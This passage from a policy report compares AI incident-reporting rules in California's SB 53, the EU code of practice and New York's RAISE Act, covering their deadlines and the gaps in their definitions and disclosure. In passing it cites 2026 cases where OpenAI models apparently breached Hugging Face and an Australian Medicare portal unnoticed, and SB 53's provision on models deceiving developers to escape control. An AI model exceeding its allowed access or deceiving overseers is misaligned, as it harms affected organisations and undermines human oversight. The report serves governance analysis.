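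No study yet seems to have measured whether developers became quieter about subjects unrelated to incidents, such as bias or environmental impact. The latest edition of the Transparency Index dates from 2025, before these events. The breach could make a reasonable test, though, because the sudden interest in incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta came largely from OpenAI's conduct rather than their own. Researchers could compare what these three companies published about bias or energy use before and after July 2026 with what developers of image generators published, since image generators are much less likely to cause such a breach. The groups would be small and not very alike. A decline would also be hard to attribute to scrutiny, because reporting on several of these subjects was already falling before 2025.

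### What the new rules cover

California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to report something about incidents or internal use. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | What developers must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
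| SB 53 | Summaries every quarter of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | California's emergency services office |
| EU code of practice | A report on each model, including how the developer uses it in developing and checking other models; serious cybersecurity breaches within 5 days; serious harm within 15 | The EU's AI Office and, for incidents, national authorities |
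| RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | New York State |

SB 53 brings internal deployment under regular scrutiny, which the older system did not. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. One company could send California a page of general assurances and another a detailed account of its monitoring, and both might comply. The EU report is due before a model goes on the market, so a company may not have to submit one for a prototype it only uses internally.

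The definitions also leave out most of what happened in 2026. As enacted, SB 53 treats an incident as critical mainly if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach might fall into that last category, but the Medicare portal and the wiki almost certainly don't. According to The Next Web, the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into either of the EU's categories.

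Whether a deadline applies can then depend on how the developer classifies an event. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki posts as an example of misalignment, and only the first kind had deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May, before either case became public, already had a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting. When an event could fit either category, the developer has a reason to choose the one without a deadline, and few outsiders know enough to object.

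The EU's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, and SB 53's start when it discovers one. That is fair, since nobody can report what they don't know, but it gives developers a reason to search less. OpenAI's review of past runs raised reporting questions that a less thorough company would never have faced. A rule setting minimum standards for monitoring internal models would reduce this problem. Audits of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would too, as long as the developer didn't choose which dates the auditors could examine.

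The reports mostly go to regulators in private. That may be enough if regulators read them closely and act on them, but Tomar's finding that US factories' emissions fell only once the figures were public gives some reason for doubt. Competitors and journalists also can't compare private reports. Publishing these reports carries a risk that publishing greenhouse gas figures didn't, because a detailed account of a security weakness can help the next attacker. Waiting to publish until the weakness is fixed would avoid most of that risk.

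None of the three rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has entered, though other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, sometimes do. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare case to every authority in the table in August, Services Australia might not have heard about it until September. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and its government has set up a taskforce to review how it handles these incidents. A duty to notify the affected organisation within a few days of discovery would have cut the 29-day delay to a few days. It would not have shortened the 55 days before discovery, when only OpenAI's staff and an agency that didn't know to look could have noticed the breach.
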